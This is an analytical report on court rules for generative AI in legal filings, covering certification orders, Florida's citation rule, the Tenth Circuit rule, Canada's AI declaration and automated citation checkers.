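| Berger (2026) | As for Wang, and also that the citations accurately reflect what the authorities contain | Every filing | The party or its lawyer | The judge may strike the filing with no chance to amend; repeated failures bring sanctions up to dismissal, default or referral to the licensing authority |

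Vaden's order contains no statement about accuracy. A lawyer could mark which passages ChatGPT wrote and comply with the order even if those passages cited fake cases, though this would violate Rule 11. The order by his colleague Choe-Groves (2025) also requires a certificate that someone has reviewed the text and research for factual and legal accuracy.

Wang's sample certificates don't quite match her rule. The rule requires a statement that a human reviewed any language the AI drafted, but the sample for AI-assisted filings covers only the cited authorities. The sample also states that the client consented, which the rule doesn't mention.

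Berger's order adds that citations must "accurately reflect the contents of such authority", which covers invented quotations attributed to real cases, as Elrod described in *Fletcher*. Her penalties are also much heavier than Wang's. A party that forgets the certificate can add it and refile under Wang's order, but under Berger's it can permanently lose a motion even if the motion is accurate.

In both courtrooms, a missing certificate is the easiest violation to detect. To find a false certificate, someone still has to look up the cases the filing cites. Striking uncertified filings therefore gets people to sign certificates but doesn't by itself get them to check their citations.

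### What counts as using AI

UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that many of the orders use "AI" and "generative AI" interchangeably. AI has helped rank results in the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw for decades, so lawyers may have to disclose AI use they don't know about. An order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas does define generative AI, roughly as a tool that learns from a large body of examples and produces new content in response to a prompt. This definition helps clarify which tools are covered, but it doesn't specify which uses of them are.

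A lawyer might search the web, read the AI summary above the links, follow a link to a real decision and write her own paragraph about it. Vaden's order doesn't apply, because no AI drafted any text in her brief, and Starr's certificate requires no extra checking. Wang's order covers use "in preparing the filing", which seems to include the search, but its sample certificate of non-use states only that AI did not "draft" the filing. Neither option in Berger's order fits, because the lawyer can't safely certify that she used no AI in "the drafting and preparation", and the alternative is written for people who used AI for some of the drafting.

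Even a ban on AI can be difficult to apply. Judge Boyko's order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, forbids any use of AI in preparing a filing but exempts information gathered from search engines such as Google or Bing. Read literally, the order lets a lawyer rely on an AI-written sentence that appears above her search results, but not on the same sentence from a chatbot.

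Grammar checkers were already a problem in 2023, when, as Grossman and colleagues noted, Grammarly was advertising itself as a generative AI writing assistant. Under Vaden's wording, whether a lawyer must disclose using a checker depends on whether the lawyer prompted it, for example by telling it to make a paragraph more formal. Automatically underlining mistakes requires no prompt. Wang and Berger specify that AI-drafted language still needs review after a human edits it, but they don't address human-written sentences edited by AI, which are what a grammar checker produces. Cautious lawyers will disclose anyway, and if they all do, disclosures will no longer help the judge identify briefs that a chatbot wrote.

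A junior lawyer's research memo is more dangerous than either, because it can bring fabricated cases into a brief. Suppose the junior gets a list of authorities from a chatbot, and a partner writes the brief in his own words but keeps the citations. Starr's form lists citations among the AI language that a human must check, but this helps only if the partner knows where they came from. If he doesn't, he can honestly certify under Berger's order that, as far as he is aware, no AI was used. Wang's rule works better here because everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign. In *Mata*, it would have required Schwartz's signature as well as LoDuca's. It may still miss a junior whose memo the partner read but didn't copy from.

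Other judges have dealt with research in opposite ways. Judge Vernon Broderick in New York requires no certificate when a lawyer uses generative AI for research, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025), although the fake cases in *Mata* came from such research. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín in California requires the lead trial lawyer to verify AI-generated content personally. Grossman objected that in big cases the lead lawyer usually doesn't check the citations.

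A certificate that covers every citation, however the lawyer found it, avoids all these problems. Magistrate Judge Kathryn Starnella in Colorado recommended this for two self-represented plaintiffs who had filed fabricated authorities. With every later filing, they would have to submit a table listing each citation, confirming that it exists and supports the point, and naming the source where they found it. Filling in the table takes far more work than signing a sentence, but much of that work is checking the citations, and a reader can check any row.

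### The constitutional challenge in *Hessert*

In April 2026, the plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Wang to withdraw the reference to her standing order in his case. He argued that the order compelled him to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and denied him due process and equal protection. He also argued that Wang was legislating from the bench and that the order intruded on work product, the material a lawyer or party prepares for a case and can usually keep from the other side.

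She rejected all of this in one sentence: "These arguments are without merit." *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, the Reason legal blog post that reported the ruling, supplies the reasoning. Courts already compel many statements in briefs, such as word counts and certificates that the filer has sent the other side a copy, and these rules generally escape First Amendment scrutiny. The comparison is convincing on free speech, but it doesn't answer the work-product objection, since a word count reveals nothing about how a lawyer prepared the case.

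Complying with Wang's order reveals at most the name of a tool. The objection is stronger against Vaden's requirement to mark AI-assisted passages, or against the advice of Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in California to keep all prompts in case they become relevant. A lawyer's prompts can show which arguments she tried and dropped. *Hessert* leaves those orders open to challenge, and a one-sentence ruling by the judge who wrote the order is unlikely to have much influence on other courts.

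### Whether an order changes behaviour

Grossman and colleagues consider the orders redundant. Rule 11 and the conduct rules already forbid filing unchecked citations, and if the penalties for breaking those rules don't deter lawyers, Grossman and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" what one judge's order would add. In the earlier model's terms, their argument is that an order changes neither the detection probability d nor the penalty S.

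Grossman and her co-authors think individual judges' AI orders do harm by raising the cost of compliance and scaring people away from useful tools. Grossman told Law360 that lawyers who must save every prompt will probably conclude, "Just don't use it." They would prefer a court-wide rule adopted after public comment, or a published warning.

The certificate that the Fifth Circuit proposed in November 2023 would have required a human to check all AI-generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis", as quoted in King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). Elrod recalled that the court received 13 comments, and some of the lawyers who commented wanted a stricter rule, according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. In June 2024 the court dropped the proposal and instead posted a notice, *Court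 Decision on Proposed Rule*, warning filers that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse" for a sanctionable offence.

Fuentes withdrew his own order after almost a year. According to the summary in Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, he told an American Bar Association panel that he had found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. In the model, the burden adds to the checking cost c. "No longer necessary" suggests that the order had once been useful, perhaps because lawyers then underestimated q, the chance of an error.

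Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, who sits in the same district as Wang, never issued an order on AI. In *Between hype and fear*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) argues that she can't tell whether a filing is accurate from whether the lawyer used AI, and that a certificate can make the filing look more careful than it is. This extends the redundancy argument, because false assurance could lower d, the chance that an error is detected. In the earlier example with a $10,000 penalty and a 10% error rate, skipping a $300 check costs the lawyer $500 on average. If judges relax when they see a certificate and detection drops from 50% to 25%, the expected loss falls to $250 and the lawyer stops checking. It is unknown whether judges do relax, and those who demand certificates may well be more suspicious than most.

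Judges who defend their orders mainly argue that the orders teach lawyers who don't know AI can invent cases. Kang told Law360 that lawyers caught with fake cases kept saying they hadn't known this, and that his order was a way to teach them. A warning requires no more work from the court after the first day. Wang and Berger both exclude the certificate from the page limit, so a lawyer working alone before one judge only has to add a line of text.

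This was a good argument in 2023, but the danger is now common knowledge among lawyers. People who represent themselves still come to court unaware of it, so they may benefit from a warning. But even repeated warnings can fail. In September 2025, according to Ropes & Gray, Judge Coleman in Chicago, who bans AI-drafted briefs, presumed that a self-represented man was still using AI after she had admonished him several times. She imposed no sanction.

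Even if an order requires only a line of text, complying is harder for a lawyer with cases before many judges, because their requirements differ. In Colorado, Judge Crews requires a certificate with opposed motions and a few other kinds, Judge Wang requires one with every filing, and Judge Dominguez Braswell requires none. Dominguez Braswell had earlier worked with colleagues to merge their separate practice standards because lawyers complained about keeping track of them. Paul Grimm, a retired judge and one of Grossman's co-authors, warned that such differences make mistakes more likely.

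Judge Gene Pratter in Philadelphia defended certification on another ground, saying that lawyers "should be putting their own skin in the game". Rule 11 already makes them answerable for what they file, but a specific certificate can make a penalty easier to impose. Where a judge must find bad faith, a lawyer who signed only the ordinary signature block can say that he trusted the tool and suspected nothing. That excuse is weaker for a lawyer who certified that he personally checked every citation, because he knows whether he did. The argument that certificates are redundant overlooks this difference. But Wang and Berger remove much of this advantage by accepting review by "the filer or another human", which lets a signer say that he thought a colleague had checked the filing.

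An order can also make detection more likely if it tells opponents where to look. Michelle Yeary, writing on the *Drug and Device Law Blog*, advises lawyers to read the other side's certificates carefully because they provide a roadmap for challenging its filings and bringing Rule 11 motions. Vaden's order helps opponents most because it requires lawyers to identify the AI-assisted passages. It also gives careless lawyers the most reason to conceal their AI use, and a judge will rarely discover this unless the brief contains an error.

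Martinson notes that lawyers kept filing fake citations despite dozens of orders, but that doesn't settle whether the orders work. So few judges issued orders that the national total would hardly have changed even if every order had worked. Grossman, a critic of the orders, expected in early 2024 that the problem would go away as lawyers learned the limits of AI, but two years later Elrod cited a database listing 239 cases of fabricated material from American lawyers alone.

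Colorado would be a reasonable place to look for an effect, since Wang, Crews and Dominguez Braswell work in the same district under different policies. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because a lawyer who learns from Wang's certificate that chatbots invent cases will presumably remember it when appearing before the other two judges.

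## Court-wide rules that certify the citations

A court-wide or statewide rule spares lawyers from tracking each judge's preferences. Courts have adopted or proposed several such rules since late 2025. Some courts have stopped asking filers whether they used AI and now ask whether the cited authorities exist. Florida made this change in five months.

### Florida drops the question about AI

On January 15, 2026, the chief judge of the state trial courts in Miami-Dade County issued *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida). Anyone who used a generative AI tool "in the preparation of" a filing had to disclose this on its face and certify that the facts, legal authority and citations had been "independently reviewed and verified for accuracy". Filers who had not used AI did not have to certify anything.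 Judges could strike a filing that broke the order, fine the filer or refer a lawyer to the state bar.

The order did not list the tools it covered. In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Christopher Benjamin, a county judge in Miami-Dade, suggested as a rule of thumb that lawyers disclose tools that create new content, but not tools that check or reformat existing material. The AI versions of Lexis and Westlaw therefore counted when a lawyer used them to draft or significantly revise a filing. Ordinary citation checkers and basic Grammarly did not count, but Grammarly's generative features did. This reading seems to leave out a lawyer who used a chatbot only for research, as Schwartz did in *Mata*.

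On May 19 the chief judge replaced the order with *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida). Filers now had to disclose AI use only if AI had drafted or generated content that appeared in the filing. Citation checks, grammar edits and routine research on AI legal platforms were exempt. But the new order expanded the certificate, requiring signers to state that they had read and verified every citation, along with any quotations, paraphrases, facts and legal analysis that AI had drafted. A lawyer who wrote her own brief needed no certificate even if her research platform had invented a case she cited, although the order separately banned relying on AI-generated citations without checking them. The order's paragraph on disclosure cites the wrong paragraph for the required wording, and the paragraph that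 contains the wording refers to itself.

Nine days later the state's highest court made all this obsolete. *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Florida Supreme Court) provides that anyone who signs a filing also represents to the court that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." This applies to lawyers and non-lawyers, whether or not they used AI. After giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard, a judge may impose penalties from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, including contempt, costs and the other side's legal fees. The change took effect on June 15. The court had not consulted beforehand, but it invited comments until August 11.

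Florida's local orders did not remain in force alongside the new rule. In a companion order, *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (Florida Supreme Court, 2026), the chief justice called them reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork". From June 15, lower courts may not require AI disclosures or AI-related certificates of accuracy by any means. They may still warn people about AI and about the penalties for inaccurate filings. Another circuit withdrew its own order on June 1, in *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida, 2026). Miami-Dade's second order was in force for less than four weeks.

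Florida's ban binds only state courts. A lawyer in Jacksonville must still provide the certificate Judge Berger requires in her federal courtroom, though state judges in the same city may not ask for one. Illinois shows why Florida made its ban mandatory. The Illinois Supreme Court issued nonbinding advice that judges not require disclosure, but several required it anyway, according to National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026).

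### What a Florida signature now covers

Florida signers make the new representation by filing, so they don't have to add a sentence. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "a bit surreal" to see the requirement on paper, since lawyers obviously should cite real law.

The wording does add a stricter standard for citations, though. Signers represent that a document has good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The item on citations has no such qualification. On its face, it makes a signer's representation false if a cited case does not exist, even if the signer reasonably trusted a colleague or a research tool. Federal Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry. Florida's version makes a penalty easier to impose once someone finds a fake case, because the judge doesn't have to work out what the signer believed.

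Read literally, the rule also covers honest slips. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested an automatic citation checker and found more than ten citation errors in appellate briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed. One brief cited a real case inaccurately, placing it in volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. The rule leaves punishment to the judge, who is unlikely to punish a wrong digit.

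The meaning of "accurately cited" is less clear for a real case. It could require only that the name, volume and page be right, or also that the case support the point. Miami-Dade's second certificate expressly covered quotations and paraphrases. If Florida's judges choose the narrow reading, an invented quotation from a real case would be covered only by the qualified promise of good grounds. Elrod described this type of error as typical by 2026. The proposed Texas rule avoids the problem by naming citations, quotations and holdings separately.

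Florida also gave up a warning, because filers who had to write out Miami-Dade's certificate read a sentence about verification each time. Now a tenant who has never heard of Rule 2.515 makes the representation without knowing it, unless the local court uses its remaining power to tell him.

### Rules that still mention AI

The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado and five nearby states, approved a rule on November 20, 2026 that takes effect on January 1, 2027, making it the first federal appeals court to adopt one. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, drawing on court documents and Reuters, reports in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026) that lawyers and people without lawyers must certify that a human checked the document before they filed it. The check must confirm that every cited source exists, that quotations and citations are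 accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. This last requirement goes beyond the narrow reading of Florida's rule.

Accounts differ on who must certify. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes mandatory review of filings that use AI, but РАПСИ's summary doesn't limit the duty to those filings. The September draft applied to documents prepared with AI, according to *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (InternetUA, 2026). If the final rule has the same limit, the appeals court will face the same disputes over what counts as using AI, and a lawyer who doesn't know that a junior used a chatbot will see no need to certify.

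As a penalty, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also fine the signer, the client or both, make them pay the opponent's costs, and start disciplinary proceedings that may end a lawyer's right to practise there. Waiver seems best for most cases, since it removes the argument that rested on a fake authority and leaves the rest of the appeal alone. The heaviest penalties, dismissing the appeal and upholding the decision, hurt only the side that appealed. The other side wants those outcomes, so a lawyer who cites invented cases to defend a judgment has less to fear.

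Chris Wolpert, the court's clerk, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept receiving AI-assisted filings that lawyers had not checked. Critics of judges' individual orders would reply that people who ignore a duty will also ignore its restatement. The rule may still deter some of them by spelling out what they can lose, and it added waiver and striking to the penalties that the court usually listed. Dismissal was not new, although when the Tenth Circuit dismissed an appeal for AI misuse in December 2025, it also rejected the appeal on its merits. The new rule drew only a handful of comments and, unlike the Fifth Circuit's abandoned plan, went ahead.

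Two other courts require verification only when filers use AI output. Connecticut's state judges issued a rule in June 2026 that makes filers independently verify every citation, legal authority and piece of evidence that generative AI produced. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violators risk sanctions that end the case. Including evidence is important because a fabricated photograph or document can't be looked up in a legal database. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas originally required only people without lawyers to verify AI output. It then planned to extend the duty to "all litigants" from December 2025, after seeing more filings with unchecked AI content, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

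New York's court system considered a gentler model rule, drafted by a committee of judges, lawyers and academics and explained in the committee's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2025). Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a court paper would have to review it carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing the paper, the filer would certify that they did this review and that the paper contains nothing fabricated.

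| Court | What triggers the duty | What the filer must verify | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts (June 2026) | Any filing | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Reprimand, contempt, striking, dismissal, costs and fees |
| Tenth Circuit (January 2027) | Any filing, or only AI-assisted ones; accounts differ | Authorities exist, quotations are accurate, and decisions support the arguments | Waiver, striking, dismissal or affirmance, fines, fees, discipline |
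| Connecticut state courts (June 2026) | Output of generative AI | Citations, legal authorities and evidence | Up to ending the case |
| Eastern District of Texas (planned for December 2025) | Output of AI | Factual and legal accuracy | Existing sanctions, including Rule 11 |
| New York model rule (proposed in 2025) | Use of generative AI | The paper contains no fabricated material | Existing sanctions |

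### New York's case against disclosure

The New York committee advised against any requirement that filers disclose AI use. It argued that a judge has no reason to care whether AI helped to draft a paper if a lawyer has reviewed it properly, and that if the lawyer hasn't, the fault is the lack of proper review. The committee limited this advice to the time of filing, so a judge who later finds a fake case can still ask where it came from.

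This argument assumes that the review has happened, but an overloaded judge can't tell whether it has. Disclosure might help her decide which filings to check first, but only if careless filers disclose as readily as careful ones, and they have good reason not to. Suppose that lawyers used AI for 60 of 100 briefs. For 50 of those, they checked the output and disclosed the use, and for the other 10 they did neither. A judge who concentrates on the disclosed briefs would spend her time on 50 sound ones and miss all 10 that nobody checked.

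The committee saw the rule mainly as a way to make filers aware that AI programs invent things. It did not expect them to have trouble understanding their duty or to avoid it deliberately. As with judges' individual orders, raising awareness is a more convincing reason for the rule when filers don't have lawyers.

The committee was more cautious than Florida about uniformity. It worried that judges would write conflicting rules, as in the federal courts, so it opposed a separate rule for the state's commercial courts. But out of respect for judges' independence, it left each judge free to adopt the model rule, write another or do nothing. The courts' administrative board put the proposal out for comment until December 29, 2025. New York appears to have adopted an AI rule by June 2026, judging by a headline in the NY Daily Record, though not necessarily in the committee's wording.

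### Whether fabricated citations are declining

The best-known count of fabricated citations comes from Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He started a database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a problem. It tracks court decisions in cases where someone filed AI-fabricated material, and he finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell about 19%, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 cases so far.

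Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, because he sees invented citations as mainly a technical problem. Henderson reports that Charlotin also credits greater awareness. Charlotin doesn't consider the problem major, and the numbers are small compared with the 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts in 2025. Still, the four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, about 60% of the database. The count is falling during 2026, but from a much higher level than in any earlier year.

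*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives reason to doubt that models have steadily improved. The researchers asked eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users, to draft the same 92 legal documents, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. The oldest versions invented or misattributed about 25% of their citations. The best version from 2024 did so for 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did so for 6.57%. Newer versions also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

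These results don't refute Charlotin, because the experiment ends before the decline begins. People filing in the summer of 2026 had newer models. Liu and colleagues also describe fabricated citations in court filings as steadily growing, but their graph shows a cumulative total, which can't go down.

Charlotin's data can't establish the cause either. A judge may rule on a fake citation months after the lawyer filed it, so a decision from early 2026 often concerns a brief written in 2025 with an older model. The latest quarters are also the least complete, because he learns of some decisions late. Judges may have grown tired of writing about fake cases and begun to deal with them informally. If errors are getting harder to spot, the count could fall while the number of faulty filings stays the same.

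There is no comparison group. Florida changed its rule while models were improving, courts were imposing more penalties and lawyers were hearing more warnings. One could compare Florida with states that made no change, but the numbers are small. Rabb (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, found only 54 Florida cases in the database in early June, and at least one came from a federal court, where the state rule doesn't apply. Even if the rule halved the rate, it could take years to distinguish the effect from chance.

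A November 16 *Texas Lawyer* headline, which Robert links to, suggested that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. This matches what Elrod saw in her court, and one would expect it from models that can look up real cases but still misread them.

### Checking citations at the moment of filing

All of these rules depend on someone finding errors after a document reaches the court. Several proposals would catch errors earlier by requiring filers to submit machine-checkable evidence, which a program can use to test a claim so that no one has to trust the person who made it.

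The National Law Review article that described the Illinois guidance proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite. The electronic filing system would compare the citations with the attachments and reject any filing that was missing a case. The article claims that an invented case could never pass because it has no text, but in *Mata*, ChatGPT wrote excerpts from the invented decisions and Schwartz attached them. To catch these, the system would have to compare each attachment with an official copy, which would make the lawyer's copy unnecessary.

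A second proposal, in National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), would make lawyers link every citation to a government site or a reputable legal database. Fake cases have no page there, so a lawyer who tries to add the link discovers the problem before filing. A clerk can also check a linked citation with one click instead of searching several databases. New York's commercial courts have allowed judges to require such links since 2020.

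Links and attachments come closer than a signature to meeting Spence's condition that a signal be harder for careless filers to produce. A lawyer who has read a case already has the link or the file, while one who copied the citation from a chatbot still has to look for it. This only helps show that the case exists, since a lawyer can link to a real decision and misquote it in the same sentence. The linking proposal also exempts people without lawyers unless a judge orders otherwise, and some of them can't afford the databases that the links would lead to.

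An automatic checker could cover more kinds of error. Liu and colleagues built a test for such programs from 1,300 short legal texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 were faulty. They took most of the texts from real appellate briefs filed before 2022 and inserted errors. The best system they tried, a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases and the web, found 84.4% of the faulty citations. In an earlier run, it caught every non-existent case and 97.1% of citations in which the name and the volume belonged to different cases.

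Errors in citations to real cases were harder to detect. The checker found 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and only 52.8% of wrong page references. Liu and colleagues attribute the last result to free databases, which often leave out the official page numbers. A stronger model than GPT-5 would not fix that, although it might well do better on the other errors.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle for a busy court. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. Since the system found 84.4% of the errors, this implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. Real briefs contain far fewer bad citations, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false. A court could hardly let such a program reject filings by itself, except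 perhaps when a cited case doesn't exist, which a lookup can clearly show. For other errors, a clerk would have to read the flagged passages, so the court would still do part of the work.

Lawyers can more easily tolerate false alarms in their own drafts, because they know the argument and can quickly dismiss a mistaken warning. If they run the checker before filing, the cost of checking (c in the earlier model) falls. If the court runs it on every filing, the detection probability d rises. Courts would then have to decide how to treat filers whose documents fail. If the system only returns the document for correction, a careless lawyer can skip the check and rely on the court's program, and any errors the program misses will go straight to the judge. A small fee for each rejected filing would discourage this, though it would fall hardest on people without lawyers.

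Liu and colleagues recommend that courts publish all their opinions for free, with official page numbers. In Canada, the free national database CanLII covers most court decisions, so a judge there can reasonably expect even someone without a lawyer to look up a case before citing it. But CanLII doesn't let automated agents search it, so a free checking program can't use it.

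## The Federal Court of Canada's AI declaration

The Federal Court of Canada asks filers whether they used AI, which Florida's courts no longer do, and its chief justice has said how many filers declared it. The court sits across the country, and most of its cases are challenges to immigration and refugee decisions. National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports that its immigration filings rose from 13,500 a year to 16,700, then to more than 24,000 in 2024. The court received no extra money to deal with them.

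### The notice and its revision

Chief Justice Paul Crampton issued the first notice on December 20, 2023. It required anyone who used AI to generate new content for a court document to declare this in the document's first paragraph, as Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) explains. Critics objected at once, including Sookman, who saw no convincing reason for a declaration when a human had properly verified the content (*Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*).

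The court kept the declaration but revised the notice on May 7, 2024. The new version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (Federal Court, 2024), gives a sample sentence stating that AI generated content in paragraphs 20 to 30. Filers need a declaration when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI only suggested changes or criticised a human's draft and the human decided what to alter. Voice recognition, document editing and other software that can't create new content are exempt. Expert reports are also exempt, because the court expects experts to disclose AI use when they describe their methods.

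The declaration only discloses AI use. The notice urges filers to verify AI output, but the sample sentence doesn't mention checking. Whoever signs the document remains responsible for its accuracy under the ordinary rules. The notice also covers people without lawyers. The court reasoned that lawyers already have professional duties, and that it would be unfair to impose special AI duties only on people who represent themselves.

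The boundary is hard to find even with the co-author test. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports on a video that the court posted in November 2024, in which Justice Alan Diner said that a lawyer who asks AI for the leading cases on a point must declare it, even if a human then confirms that the cases exist. He also said that AI translation needs a declaration but a grammar checker does not. A lawyer who had read only the notice could reasonably think that a list of cases was a recommendation, and that she was the sole author of the paragraph she wrote from it.

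### Three or four declarations

When the court posted the video, ten months after the first notice, it had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Crampton later said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had included one, which is at most about one in 7,000. In October 2025, he said in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) that when someone at a conference asks who is using AI, "you get more than half the room putting their hands up".

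Four declarations in 28,000 filings make widespread non-compliance very likely. If just 1% of the filings contained text that required a declaration, 280 filers should have made one, and no more than 1.4% of them did. Full compliance would mean that only four filings contained such text.

But nobody can calculate the rate of non-compliance from these numbers. A lawyer who raised a hand at the conference may use AI only to summarise documents or write emails, which the notice doesn't cover, and may never appear in the Federal Court. People at a conference may also be keener on new technology than other lawyers. The 28,000 filings appear to be new cases, each of which can involve several documents, so more documents than that could have carried a declaration. Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*, finds too little data to say how widely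 Canadian litigants use AI to draft.

The figure also doesn't show why declarations are missing. Crampton suggested that people were not using AI, did not know about the notice or were ignoring it. People without lawyers could plausibly have been unaware of the notice, and they account for most of the Canadian decisions that mention AI misuse. Some lawyers may have misjudged what counts as co-authorship. A document without a declaration may still be accurate, since a lawyer can check everything a chatbot wrote without disclosing its use.

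The court seems not to have published a later count. In October 2025, Crampton said that very few lawyers had declared AI use but gave no new number. The court also did not take part in the survey of Canadian courts that Mach published in June 2026 (*Canadian Lawyer survey*). AI errors have become more visible since 2024. Law360 Canada (2026) counted seven Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

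Lawyers who know about the notice still have a reason not to declare AI use. The court promises that a declaration "in and of itself" will not count against anyone, but Crampton has explained that the declaration's purpose is to let the other side examine the citations and evidence more closely than usual. Declaring AI use therefore invites the opponent to look for mistakes, which is unwelcome even when the work is sound.

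### From videos to costs orders

The court first tried to explain the rule through videos. Diner's English video runs for more than 14 minutes and had a little over 400 views after its first few days. Justice Sébastien Grammond recorded a separate one in French. Videos can help people who don't know or understand the rule, but they give people who have decided to ignore it no new reason to comply.

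In *Hussein v. Canada*, an Egyptian family challenged the rejection of its refugee claim. Their lawyer wanted to add a document about a criminal investigation in Egypt and cited three cases in support. The court could not find some of his authorities and told him to supply copies. It issued four such directions before he admitted using Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration lawyers. *AI in Canada* (Reingold and Burns, 2025) reports that the tool had invented two of the cases and that the third, though real, did not support the point he cited it for. He had not checked any of them. *Costs to be awarded in immigration proceeding* (Thiele, 2025) reports that he said he had thought the cases reflected well-established law, and that the fake ones did not affect his argument.

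Associate Judge Catharine Moore held that his failure to reveal the AI use until after the fourth direction amounted to an attempt to mislead the court. In April 2025 she gave him ten days to argue why he should not pay costs personally. On June 20, while her decision was pending, the court amended its general practice guidelines to warn that anyone who ignored the AI notice might have to pay costs or face a contempt charge.

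Four days later the Federal Court (2025) published Moore's decision, which ordered the lawyer to pay the immigration minister 100 Canadian dollars. She took into account that he had apologised and had not charged his clients. She also criticised the minister's side for not responding to any of the four directions, and did not want it to profit from its inaction. A drawback of using costs as a punishment is that the money goes to the opponent. A fine payable to the court would have let her punish the lawyer without rewarding the minister.

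Moore wrote that the real issue was "the failure to declare that use". But a declaration would not have made the two cases real, and it probably would not have helped much in this case. Diner had said the court hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking, but here they stayed silent even after the court began asking for copies.

The next penalties were heavier. In July 2025 Justice Simon Fothergill removed a self-represented man's motion papers from the court file because they cited a fake case, and ordered him to pay $500 (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court judge strikes SRL’s submission in employment dispute*). That was five times what the lawyer in *Hussein* paid. In March 2026 the court ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs, which come close to the opponent's full legal bill (Singh, 2026, *Federal Court imposes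 solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*).

### What $100 deters

In the earlier incentive model, a self-interested lawyer discloses AI use only if the chance of discovery (g) times the penalty for hiding it (F) exceeds the damage from admitting it (R). If F is $100, a lawyer who expects more than $100 in damage from admitting AI use will stay silent even if discovery is certain.

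Judges usually learn of hidden AI use from an error, so discovery is far from certain. Suppose, as before, that one unchecked filing in ten contains a serious error and that half of these errors come to light. Then g is 5%, and the expected penalty for not declaring AI use is $5. For a lawyer who has checked everything, g is close to zero, so in practice the penalty falls on people whose undeclared work also contains mistakes.

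An order to pay $100 is also too small to make anyone check. If checking a brief costs $300, a lawyer who was certain the court would find a fake case in it would still save $200 by skipping the check and paying the $100. As with the American fines, the damage to the lawyer's reputation may be far worse than the order.

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Inconsistent consequences*, reviewed 177 Canadian decisions on AI misuse up to June 2026. In 60 of them, the court or tribunal noticed the problem and imposed no sanction. Five costs orders made lawyers pay personally, for a total of $18,450. One lawyer owed $17,550 of that, and the other four owed $900 between them. A 5% risk of a $17,550 penalty has an expected cost of about $880, which makes checking clearly worthwhile. The same risk of a $225 penalty, the average for the other four, has an expected cost of about $11. Wilson (2026), in *Ontario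 lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law*, reports a larger penalty from June 2026, but a lawyer can't predict whether a penalty will be large or small.

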